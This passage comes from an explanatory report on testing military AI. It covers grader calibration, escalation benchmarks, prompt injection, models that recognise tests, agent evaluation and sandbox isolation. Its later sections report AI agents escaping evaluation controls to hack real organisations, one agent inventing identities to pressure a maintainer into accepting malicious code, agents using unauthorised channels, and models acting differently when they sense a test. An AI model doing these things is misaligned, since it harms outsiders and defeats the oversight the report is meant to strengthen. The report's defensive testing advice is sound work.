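θ = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) ÷ (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

With the numbers above, θ = (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.39 ÷ 0.65, or 60 per cent.

With this grader, the uncorrected score is too high for models that are right less than about 86 per cent of the time and too low for models that are right more often. The grader also makes models look more alike. True rates of 60 and 80 per cent would appear as 69 and 82.

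To learn the grader's error rates, testers need a calibration set of answers that experts have also marked. If the brigade has the grader mark 1,000 answers and its experts mark 100 good and 100 bad ones, the corrected estimate is 60 per cent with a margin of about eight points. Having the grader mark a million more answers would only reduce the margin to about seven points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small calibration set. Expert time is still the limit, but the experts mark 200 answers instead of 1,000.

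The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the test answers as on the calibration set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one calibration set for two models can reverse their order. For example, a second model might be right only 55 per cent of the time but write more persuasive bad answers, half of which the grader passes. Its raw score would be 75 per cent. Correcting that score with the grader's error rates on the first model would give 69 per cent, nine points ahead of the first model, which is actually five points better. The brigade should calibrate the grader separately for each model it compares.

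Experts also disagree with one another. In the MA-Bench study, four planners marked the same 190 items and split two against two on 26. On the other 164, the grader agreed with the majority 78 per cent of the time. It did worst on the most serious mistakes, which it found in ten of 22 verdicts, while the planners found them in two. Confusing wording may explain part of this, and the team later corrected 13 items. Still, the benchmark's finding that models make about four listed mistakes per brief is less reliable than its finding about omissions.

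### How easily graders change their verdicts

A grader's verdict can depend on how testers phrase the instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 graders 880 items under two wordings that asked for the same thing. A grader can give different verdicts even on identical instructions, so they also repeated each wording and subtracted the disagreement between repeats. For example, a grader that gives the same verdict 96 per cent of the time on identical instructions and 90 per cent on reworded ones has lost six points to the wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when graders rated a summary from one to five. This is a reason to prefer pass-or-fail items like those in MA-Bench. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording changed the majority verdict on several of ten questions. Testers should recalibrate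 the grader if they change it or its instructions.

Some graders hardly respond to the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the conversations or their answers, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8 per cent of verdicts flipped for one model's answers and 32.2 per cent for another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small, old model wrote them, but that is unlikely to explain why so few verdicts flipped. The brigade could run the same check on its own grader in an afternoon, using 50 criteria that an officer has reversed by hand.

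Graders can also reverse their verdicts when someone challenges them in conversation. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found this in graders that gave consistent verdicts on repeated runs. Their stated confidence didn't show which verdicts were vulnerable. The harness should therefore give the grader one message, record the verdict and end the exchange. Testers should also plant requests for a high mark in some answers to see whether the grader complies.

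### False statements and inconsistent answers

Testers can measure false statements by splitting an answer into separate claims and looking for each one in the source documents. If a summary makes 40 claims, and the documents support 36, contradict one and don't mention three, 10 per cent of the claims lack support. The contradiction matters most to the planners, but an invented detail can be harder to catch because nothing in the documents contradicts it.

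Testers have to measure coverage as well as false claims, since a model that wrote almost nothing would make almost no false claims. On MA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes, about three per brief, but ranked fifth in coverage of the required content. A commander who fears false alarms might reasonably choose a different model from one who fears missing something.

The most common mistakes concerned certainty, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as established. When models listed the known facts in a situation, they made the flagged mistake in 44 per cent of the cases where it was possible. That figure may be too high, because the grader tended to find too many mistakes. Military reports routinely carry labels such as "unconfirmed", and it's easy to test whether a model's summary keeps them. The brigade could take 100 reports, change only that label, and count how often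 the summary changes with it.

Developers report that their models invent fewer facts than before. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. However, Claude is not on GenAI.mil because of a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Developers' general tests also don't measure how often a model will drop the word "unconfirmed".

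A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, and the runs are independent, the chance that it is right on all of five runs is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent. Two officers who ask it the same question will get one right and one wrong answer 32 per cent of the time. Reporting only the average would hide this variation.

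### Escalation in simulated crises

Tests of escalation put a model in charge of a state, or ask it to advise one, and record how much force it chooses. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear strikes. Those models are now obsolete, but Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set newer ones against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The newer models reduced their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew, and the taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain them.

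The largest test so far covers single decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike.

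Models chose one of the nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of responses. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose a nuclear strike less than 2 per cent of the time. Answers were the same across all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the model might have given the opposite advice on another run. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear strikes most often.

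The choice of country affected the nuclear share more than the wording did. The share was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Adding sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike increased the share by at most eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

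The fixed options may have distorted some results. Models may have looked hostile partly because they could not choose to cooperate with conditions. Two models declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time. But when the team reran a few prompts with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

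Newer versions have since replaced most of the eight models, so the method is more useful to testers than the scores. The method also has no human baseline, and no rate of threats is obviously correct, because a threat can sometimes prevent a war. A programme could still limit inconsistency. For example, the brigade might require that no more than 2 per cent of its border-incident prompts produce advice to open fire on some runs and hold fire on others.

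### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and may confuse the two. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or captured document, hoping the model will follow them. As a result, military planners could receive a summary that leaves out a threat, with no sign of interference.

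Testers can safely measure how often a model follows instructions planted in a document by using instructions with a harmless effect, such as adding a code word to the summary. They vary the wording, the type of document and the position of the planted text, and count how often the code word appears. They also need documents with no planted instructions, and documents containing genuine orders that the model should report but not carry out. A defence that made the model ignore every sentence phrased as a command would be useless to a military staff, whose documents are full of such sentences.

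Models are getting better at resisting these attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model had the best result to date on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was the most robust model that Anthropic had tested on an outside benchmark of hidden instructions. These results rank models, but the brigade also needs to know how often attacks succeed, and even a low rate may be too high. If an enemy plants 100 independent attacks, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 per cent.

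The damage a language model can cause depends on what it is able to do. If it only writes summaries, an analyst can compare them with the originals. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that if a model can also send messages or run software, evaluators need to test whole sequences of actions.

### When models recognise a test

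All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but that assumption has become weaker. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed it was being tested and asked the evaluators to be honest about it. According to Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports published with its models, Sonnet 5 stated that it was in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. The card for Mythos 5 reports that the model recognized tests at significant rates without always saying so. Searching its written reasoning for the word "test" will therefore miss some cases.

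OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draws the consequence for safety claims: an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Suppose a model recognises 40 per cent of the brigade's tests and breaks a rule in 1 per cent of those, but in 6 per cent of the rest. The measured rate is

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 6 = 4 per cent

and if the model never suspects a test in real work, the true rate is 6 per cent. More tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

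Testers can make their scenarios harder for a model to recognise as tests. Invented place names, tidy documents and an obvious temptation all reveal a test. The brigade could instead use old message traffic from exercises, including its spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments, and ask a separate model to pick out the tests from a mixture of tests and real requests. Tests that it identifies easily need rewriting. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that a filter for unrealistic scenarios in one testing tool cut recognition by 47 per cent, and that OpenAI found far less recognition in tests based on real use.

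Developers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring recognition that the model does not express and on suppressing the internal activity associated with it. In an earlier experiment of this kind on Sonnet 4.5, according to Longterm Wiki, suppression cut stated recognition from 80 per cent to between zero and 40 per cent, and misaligned behaviour rose from zero to between 1 and 9 per cent. Part of that rise could be a side effect of altering the model, but it is still a reason to doubt the original figure of zero.

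This method requires access to the model's parameters, which the brigade won't have for a commercial model on GenAI.mil. The brigade's contract could ask the supplier to run the experiment on the brigade's own scenarios and share the results. If the brigade can't get those results, it can run two versions of each scenario, one that is obviously a test and one that is realistic. If the model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the obvious versions and 5 per cent of the realistic ones, the brigade should plan for a rate of at least 5 per cent in use.

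## Testing AI agents that plan and act over many steps

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds, including for targeting. The CDAO leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. It builds on work by Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

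Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but its announcement does not describe any tests or set a threshold. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

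Suppose the brigade wants an agent to plan its drone searches. Each evening the agent reads patrol reports, checks the weather and the drones' batteries, books airspace, and drafts a schedule for an officer to approve. It keeps notes from one day to the next and hands parts of the job to two smaller agents, one for batteries and one for airspace. An early mistake can affect every later step, and the agent may act on the mistake before the officer sees the schedule.

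### Why the usual methods fit agents poorly

In August 2026 Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods could support promises like the one made for Agent Network. They screened 26 public documents, mainly on American, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 test practices. Each practice had to come from a document that made clear what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. The team also interviewed about a dozen people from military testing, defence purchasing, AI evaluation and policy. They then identified the assumptions behind each practice about the system under test, and found eight that hold less well for agents. They sorted these eight into four groups and illustrated them with fictional command scenarios.

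Three assumptions are that testers can describe in advance what the system might do, what information it will receive, and which other systems it will use. If so, they can divide the possibilities into classes and test a few examples of each. In one scenario, an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both moves reassign a unit, so testers who put them in the same class might try only the harmless one. Finer classes would separate these two moves, but the agent can combine units, times and places in more ways than testers can list.

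Testers also assume that repeated trials sample the same process, that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and that the system's goal stays fixed. Another of the study's agents maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch officer to the next. It includes its earlier inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a retest, but the agent now works from a memory that the testers never examined.

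Testers also assume, sometimes wrongly, that parts that work separately will work together. In a planning scenario, one agent assigns the planning of supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three others. Each returns a sound plan, but the three plans may be based on different positions for the same forces, or on different timetables. The inconsistency appears only when the coordinating agent combines the plans. Human staff officers might have noticed it while talking to one another, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

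The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. That person must understand what the system is doing and have the time and authority to stop it. The force-allocation agent produces proposals as fast as the situation changes, so officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. As with Maven's operators, a high approval rate wouldn't show whether the officers were still checking the proposals, so Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often operators reject them and recording why.

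Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, not from experiments, so they can't show how large the effects are. They found their interviewees through personal contacts and read only public documents. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers may use methods that no manual describes. The study is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence that Agent Network or any other system is unsafe. Its argument about memory is hard to dispute, since an agent that acts on its notes can behave differently when the notes change.

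### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that an agent system will behave in the field as it did in tests. An assurance case might support ten narrower claims if the methods mature.

| What testers would have to show | Example for the brigade's agent |
|---|---|
| They trust the agent only in a stated role and conditions | It plans searches for up to eight drones in the brigade's own airspace |
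| They can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable result | A schedule based on yesterday's forecast fails, even if the weather hasn't changed |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they take effect | The agent can't cancel another unit's booking without an officer's approval |
| They can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | They know how much schedules differ when nothing has changed |
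| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | They can trace a new search area to a particular report |
| A correction reaches everything that depends on it in time | A withdrawn report stops affecting schedules within five minutes |
| They can measure and explain how the agents behave differently together | The battery agent makes the same errors in the full system as it did alone |
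| They can observe and test the messages between agents | They can read and alter what the airspace agent sends |
| They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | They can find which agent first gave a wrong location |
| They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the combined system | They notice if the agents start reserving airspace they don't need |

The study proposes no claims about supervision, because evidence for them depends on studies of human operators that it did not cover.

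The claim about the agent's role is modeled on the practice of driverless car makers, who declare the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle and test it within those limits. This practice is harder to apply to military agents, because an enemy can deliberately create conditions outside any limits the testers declare.

### Checking the path as well as the result

The brigade could compare each schedule with one that an experienced officer had approved, but this could miss mistakes the agent made while producing it. The agent might skip the weather check and reuse yesterday's forecast, which happens to be right. It might also book another unit's airspace and release it ten minutes later, leaving no trace in the final schedule. Either fault could cause trouble on another day.

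Testers therefore need a log of every tool the agent used, with the time, the request and the reply. They shouldn't require one exact sequence of steps, because an agent can properly check the batteries before or after the weather. They can instead write rules that every acceptable path must follow:

- The agent reads a forecast issued within the last six hours before it assigns a drone.
- It never requests airspace outside the brigade's zone.
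- It asks an officer before it changes another unit's booking.

Suppose the agent produces an acceptable schedule in 180 of 200 runs but breaks at least one of these rules in 27 of those 180. Its success rate is 90 per cent if only the schedule counts, but 76.5 per cent (153 of 200) if the agent must also follow the rules.

Software can check rules about order, time and place, but a human or a model has to read the log to judge whether the agent had a good reason to search one valley before another. The agent's written reasoning can easily mislead a model grader. Richard and colleagues cite research by Khalifa and others in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. The brigade should therefore base its scores on the recorded actions and use the agent's explanations only to help find out what went wrong.

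### Repeating runs from a fixed starting state

An agent can take different paths on the same task, so a single run is weak evidence. To measure the variation, testers repeat the task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. They have to restore the memory before each run, or the agent may read its notes from the previous attempt and the runs will no longer be independent.

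If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in eight runs out of eight is

0.9<sup>8</sup> = 0.43

An officer who relies on it for eight evenings will therefore more likely than not receive at least one bad schedule.

The average also doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or consistently on a few. One agent might succeed 90 per cent of the time on every task. Another might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth, perhaps because it can't handle two drones sharing a landing site. Both average 90 per cent. With eight runs of each task, the first agent would succeed in all eight on about 43 per cent of tasks, and the second on 90 per cent. The second agent is easier to use safely, because the brigade can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person. Testers can see this difference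 only if they run each task several times and report the results by task.

Long tasks are demanding even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.37

If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, it must succeed at each step about 99.95 per cent of the time to finish 95 per cent of 100-step tasks.

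If an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs four errors in five, only 0.2 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises to 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or 82 per cent. Errors may also cluster, because one wrong belief can spoil many later steps. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors but makes the bad runs worse. Testers therefore can't calculate an agent's reliability from its score on single steps and have to run whole tasks. By the zero-failure formula, 59 independent runs without a failure would support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent fails on fewer than 5 per cent of similar tasks.

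Ordinary variation between runs also affects comparisons between versions. If the old agent succeeds in 180 of 200 runs and the new one in 186, the gain is three percentage points with a margin of error of about 5.5, so the brigade would have no good evidence of an improvement. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

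### Recording and replaying a failure

Testers may not be able to reproduce a failed run. Record-and-replay tools save everything that passes between the agent's software and the outside, including the model's responses, tool outputs and retrieved documents. Testers can then rerun the task with the saved replies in place of live ones.

Suppose the agent gave one drone two missions at the same time. The log shows that the battery agent had reported the drone as two separate aircraft. Testers correct the message and replay the run 20 times, using the saved tool outputs but running the model live. If the double booking disappears, the message was almost certainly part of the cause. If it still happens in half of the runs, the agent has another fault.

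A replay tests different things depending on which replies come from the recording. If the model's responses are also recorded, the run tests whether the surrounding software handles them in the same way, but it does not test the model. A recording also contains replies only to the requests that the agent made the first time. If a repaired version asks for a different patrol report, the harness has no reply to return, and testers need a simulator or a fresh run. A successful replay reproduces the recorded case but does not show that the live system is now reliable.

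### Varying the agent's memory

Testers can measure how an agent's memory affects its behaviour by changing only the memory and keeping the task and tools the same. Suppose the brigade's agent has a month of notes and sends a drone to the northern valley in 35 of 50 runs. With no notes, it does so in 10 of 50. Testers then remove the notes one at a time. When they remove a note that the enemy uses the valley for supplies, the figure falls from 35 to 12, so that note explains most of the difference.

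The brigade would next want to know where the agent's note about the route came from. If a patrol saw supply trucks there, the agent was right to use the note. If the agent inferred the route from a single unconfirmed report, it has been treating a guess as a fact for weeks. Testers can find out only if the system labels each note with its source and time when the agent writes it. Richard and colleagues found that systems rarely do this.

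Testers should also plant false notes, since an enemy might find a way to do the same, and check that the agent stops using withdrawn information. They could withdraw a report and measure how long it continues to affect the schedule. Deleting the original may not be enough, because the agent may already have copied its content into a summary or passed it to the airspace agent. Suppose 18 of 20 withdrawn reports stop having any effect within five minutes, but two persist for days in a summary. Finding out why those two persisted would be more useful to the brigade than knowing the average delay.

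Testers can run a similar test on messages between agents by changing a location in the battery agent's message and checking whether the next agent questions it, repeats it or presents it with more confidence. A format check won't catch a wrong location that has the right number of digits. Testing each agent alone isn't enough either. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs from two models less than 3 per cent of the time when attacking them separately and 43 per cent when combining them. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figures don't predict how often a military system would fail.

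### Checking rules before an action takes effect

An agent acts by sending requests to other software. A separate program can check each request against a set of rules and block any that breaks them, much as the drone's monitor takes over before the drone crosses a boundary. Some designs also verify the rules mathematically before deployment, so the program only has to make a quick check while the agent is working.

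The brigade can test this program without the agent by sending it, say, 1,000 forbidden requests and, to check that it doesn't block too much, 1,000 permitted ones. If the program blocks all the forbidden requests, the zero-failure formula supports a claim that fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar requests would get through. Testers then connect the agent and count how many of its requests the program blocks, as they counted the drone monitor's interventions.

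Rules that limit single actions can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose the agent may move another unit's booking by up to ten minutes without asking. Six ten-minute moves in the same direction would shift the booking by an hour without breaking the rule. The brigade should limit the total change and include such sequences in its tests.

Some goals are too vague to enforce this way. A program can't enforce "Keep the main attack protected" until an officer specifies which units must stay where, and for how long. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such checks for the limits on an agent's role. A program could stop the force-allocation agent from moving any unit on a protected list, but it couldn't determine which units belong on it.

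### Isolating the test environment

An agent under test can harm people outside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models then compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

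The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied it had left a connection open. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, another reached the same conclusion but then rejected it, and the newest model stopped. Three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer. Anthropic later raised its count to four incidents, all in environments from the same company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million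 transcripts to find four models*.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding any of them.

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

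The ten runs are 8 per cent of the total, but nine of them were among the 43 made by Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21 per cent. Even that rate is hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents also communicated through unauthorised channels. Isolation therefore protects the test results as well as outsiders, because testers can't calculate a meaningful success rate if one run can help another.

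AISI also found faults in its own set-up. Some prompts misled the agent into treating the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, and the evaluation had no live monitoring. AISI's security team noticed the problem only when unusual traffic left the network.

These tests measured hacking ability with the developers' usual safeguards off, but agents have also misbehaved on more ordinary tasks. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

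Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its models. Most would suit the brigade:

- Block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment before the real test, under close supervision and without internet access.
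- Confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be wrong.
- Run a monitor that ends the test and alerts a person if the agent goes beyond its limits.

The brigade should cut the test off from live systems on a classified network as well as from the internet, because an agent with access to those systems could cancel a real flight or send a false location to the artillery. The agent should get copies of the booking and message systems, and accounts that don't work on the live ones. Before each test, a technician can try to reach a live server from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

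A sealed copy is safer but less realistic. Anthropic later tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulated copy of a scenario in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company called concerning. They took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do on a real network. The brigade can make its test more realistic by giving the agent a one-way feed of live patrol reports while sending all the agent's bookings to the copy.

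## What automated tools can test and what people must test

The brigade's pipeline can run thousands of tests overnight, but it scores only what someone has written a rule for. Officers and analysts can judge things the rules don't cover, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent.

Automated tests take a lot of work to set up and very little to repeat. Suppose the brigade spends 300 hours building a pipeline that cuts the staff time for each release from 12 hours to one. The pipeline saves 11 hours a release, so it makes up for the setup time after 28 releases. A model that changes every week would reach that point in about six months. For a prototype with only three releases, testing by hand would take less time.

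Software also covers more of the conditions on the testers' list, and a fixed scoring rule gives the same output the same score every time. Software can even find surprising failures, such as the drone crossing its boundary in a tailwind, but only because testers had defined a crossing as a failure. A soldier watching the flights might notice a problem that no measure in the test plan would have caught, such as the drone always circling over the brigade's own headquarters before it sets off, which would show the enemy where the headquarters is.

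An automated test can have higher validity than a test that relies on people, meaning that it better predicts performance in use. A trial with real analysts includes their fatigue and mistakes, which a test of the model alone leaves out. But rested analysts who know that their colonel is watching will probably check more carefully than they would at four in the morning. For recall over the brigade's terrain, an automated run on 5,000 real vehicles is better evidence than the opinion of an expert who has watched 20.

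| Question | Main method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has recall fallen since the last version? | Automation | It needs the same footage and the same scoring |
| Does the "off" command still work? | Automation | Software can send it thousands of times overnight |
| Which combination of conditions causes failures? | Automation | There are too many to try by hand, though experts must list the conditions |
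| Is a plan tactically sound? | Experts | Several different plans may be good |
| What could go wrong that nobody has listed? | Experts | There is no rule to score against yet |
| How much harm would an error do? | Experts | It depends on the mission or the patient |
| Do analysts notice the model's mistakes? | Operator trial | It depends on workload, training and trust |
| Do people decide better with the AI than without it? | Operator trial | Neither can be tested alone |

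### What the GOMS study measured

Dorn and four colleagues at General Atomics, the maker of the YFQ-42A, put a number on the benefits of automation. Dorn, Ulloa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Defense AI with Simulation-Driven CI/CD*, report that an automated pipeline cut human-computer interactions by up to 80 to 90 per cent while improving test coverage. (CI/CD stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery, the practice of building, testing and releasing software automatically whenever it changes.)

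One study compared two ways of testing and releasing a simple AI behaviour, which issued basic flight commands without planning ahead. In the manual process, engineers set up the test environment, loaded the model and data, ran scripts, read the logs and archived the results. In the automated process, submitting new code started all of these steps, including a simulation.

To estimate the work involved, the team used GOMS, which stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. An "operator" here is a basic action, such as a keystroke, a mouse movement or a mental decision. A method is a sequence of operators that achieves a goal, and selection rules determine which method a person uses. The analyst gives each action an average time and adds them up. For example, if starting a test takes 20 keystrokes at 0.2 seconds each, four mouse movements at 1.1 seconds and three decisions at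 1.35 seconds, the estimate is

20 × 0.2 + 4 × 1.1 + 3 × 1.35 = 12.45 seconds

The study's estimates were:

| Step | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Building the software | 2–3 hours per component | Under 5 minutes |
| Testing each unit | 4–9 hours, 1–2 of them a person's time | Under 5 minutes |
| Testing interfaces | 2–3 days per component | 15–30 minutes |
| Setting up a simulation | 1–3 days | Under 1 hour |
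| Running the simulation | 1–2 hours | 20–30 minutes |
| Whole cycle | 10–15 hours of a person's time | 2–3 hours of computer time |

The last row compares a person's time with a computer's, so the 80 to 90 per cent isn't a reduction in either. The saving in people's time could well be larger, and would be at least 95 per cent if an engineer spent half an hour reviewing each automated cycle. But the paper still has the placeholder "X%" in two places where a result should be, and its figures cover a single rudimentary behaviour.

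The claim about coverage isn't based on any measurement. Dorn and colleagues didn't count the faults either process found or the conditions either one tested. The number of interactions would fall equally whether a team used ten saved hours to run more scenarios or ran the same ones and released sooner.

The pipeline may also remove some useful interactions. In the manual interface test, an engineer reads logs, compares outputs and writes down deviations, while in the automated test the engineer sees a pass or a fail on a dashboard. Reading logs is tedious, but an engineer who does it might notice that a drone reached the right place by a strange route.

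A better experiment would be to plant 40 known faults in copies of the software, give both processes the same number of days, and count the faults each one finds and the false alarms it raises. Someone who works on neither process should choose the faults, because engineers who wrote the pipeline's checks would tend to plant the kinds of fault those checks catch.

### Crowdsourced red-teaming of medical chatbots

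In late 2024 the CDAO instead recruited many military clinicians and health analysts, working with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, to look for faults in three well-known language models. The volunteers tested the models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They used fictional cases, and the organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025).

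More than 200 people took part and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these included demographic bias but gave few other details. The total is weak evidence of how safe the models are. Testers would need to know how many prompts the volunteers tried and how many reports were duplicates to calculate a failure rate. They would also need to know how serious each finding was, because one wrong drug dose matters more than 800 awkward phrasings.

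The CDAO planned to use the exercise to build benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers. It was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. The same programme had offered cash in 2024 to people who found biases in chatbots, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The acting head of health affairs expected the exercise's findings to shape department policy, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). In late 2025 the Defense Health Agency began a limited release of a tool that records and analyses conversations. Findings about faulty note summaries should have been useful for that tool.

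The exercise compared three models with one another, not volunteers with automated attacks, so it can't show that software would have missed the 800 findings. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), which describes a similar civilian workshop, argues that clinicians can recognise dangerous answers that developers without clinical training might miss. The workshop's participants wrote realistic prompts instead of malicious ones, because a doctor using a chatbot isn't trying to make it fail. Software is better at attacks that depend on calculation. No volunteer could have worked out by hand the tiny pixel changes that made a detector label trucks as snowboards.

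Software can also retest the faults that people find. The workshop's organisers retried every prompt on all their models two to four months later to see whether the faults remained. If the CDAO had one prompt for each of 800 findings and ran each prompt ten times on each of three models, it would get 24,000 answers overnight. A clinician reading one a minute would need 400 hours to mark them, so an automated grader would have to mark most of them and clinicians would check a sample.

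A programme that uses both methods can estimate how many faults neither has found. Suppose volunteers find 60 distinct faults and software finds 90, of which 30 are the same. The software found half of the volunteers' faults. If it also found half of all the faults, the total is

90 ÷ 0.5 = 180

Together the two methods have found 120 faults, so about 60 remain. This estimate assumes that faults found by one method are no more or less likely to be found by the other. More than 60 remain if both methods tend to find the obvious faults, and fewer if they are good at finding different kinds.

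### Running an operator trial

To learn whether a unit makes better decisions with the AI, the brigade needs to compare its analysts alone, the model alone, and the analysts using the model, as MYSTIC DEPOT requires for language models. Neither red-teaming nor an automated testing pipeline can measure that difference.

Suppose 24 analysts search drone footage for armoured vehicles, once with the model and once without. If everyone worked unaided first, practice could look like a benefit of the model. For example, if analysts start at 60 per cent correct, a first session of practice adds eight points, and the model adds four, they would score 60 per cent unaided and then 72 per cent with the model. The brigade would conclude that the model added 12 points.

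The brigade can solve this by randomly assigning half of the analysts to use the model first. They would score 64 with it and then 68 without it. Across both halves, the average is 68 with the model and 64 without, which gives the correct difference of four. The brigade also needs two sets of footage, each used equally often with and without the model, in case one set is easier. It then runs the model without analysts on both sets.

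*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) reports a trial of software that advises people who control several drones. Its hypotheses concerned targets found, area covered, and operators' satisfaction and mental demand. All the operators completed four scenarios in the same order, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of practice.

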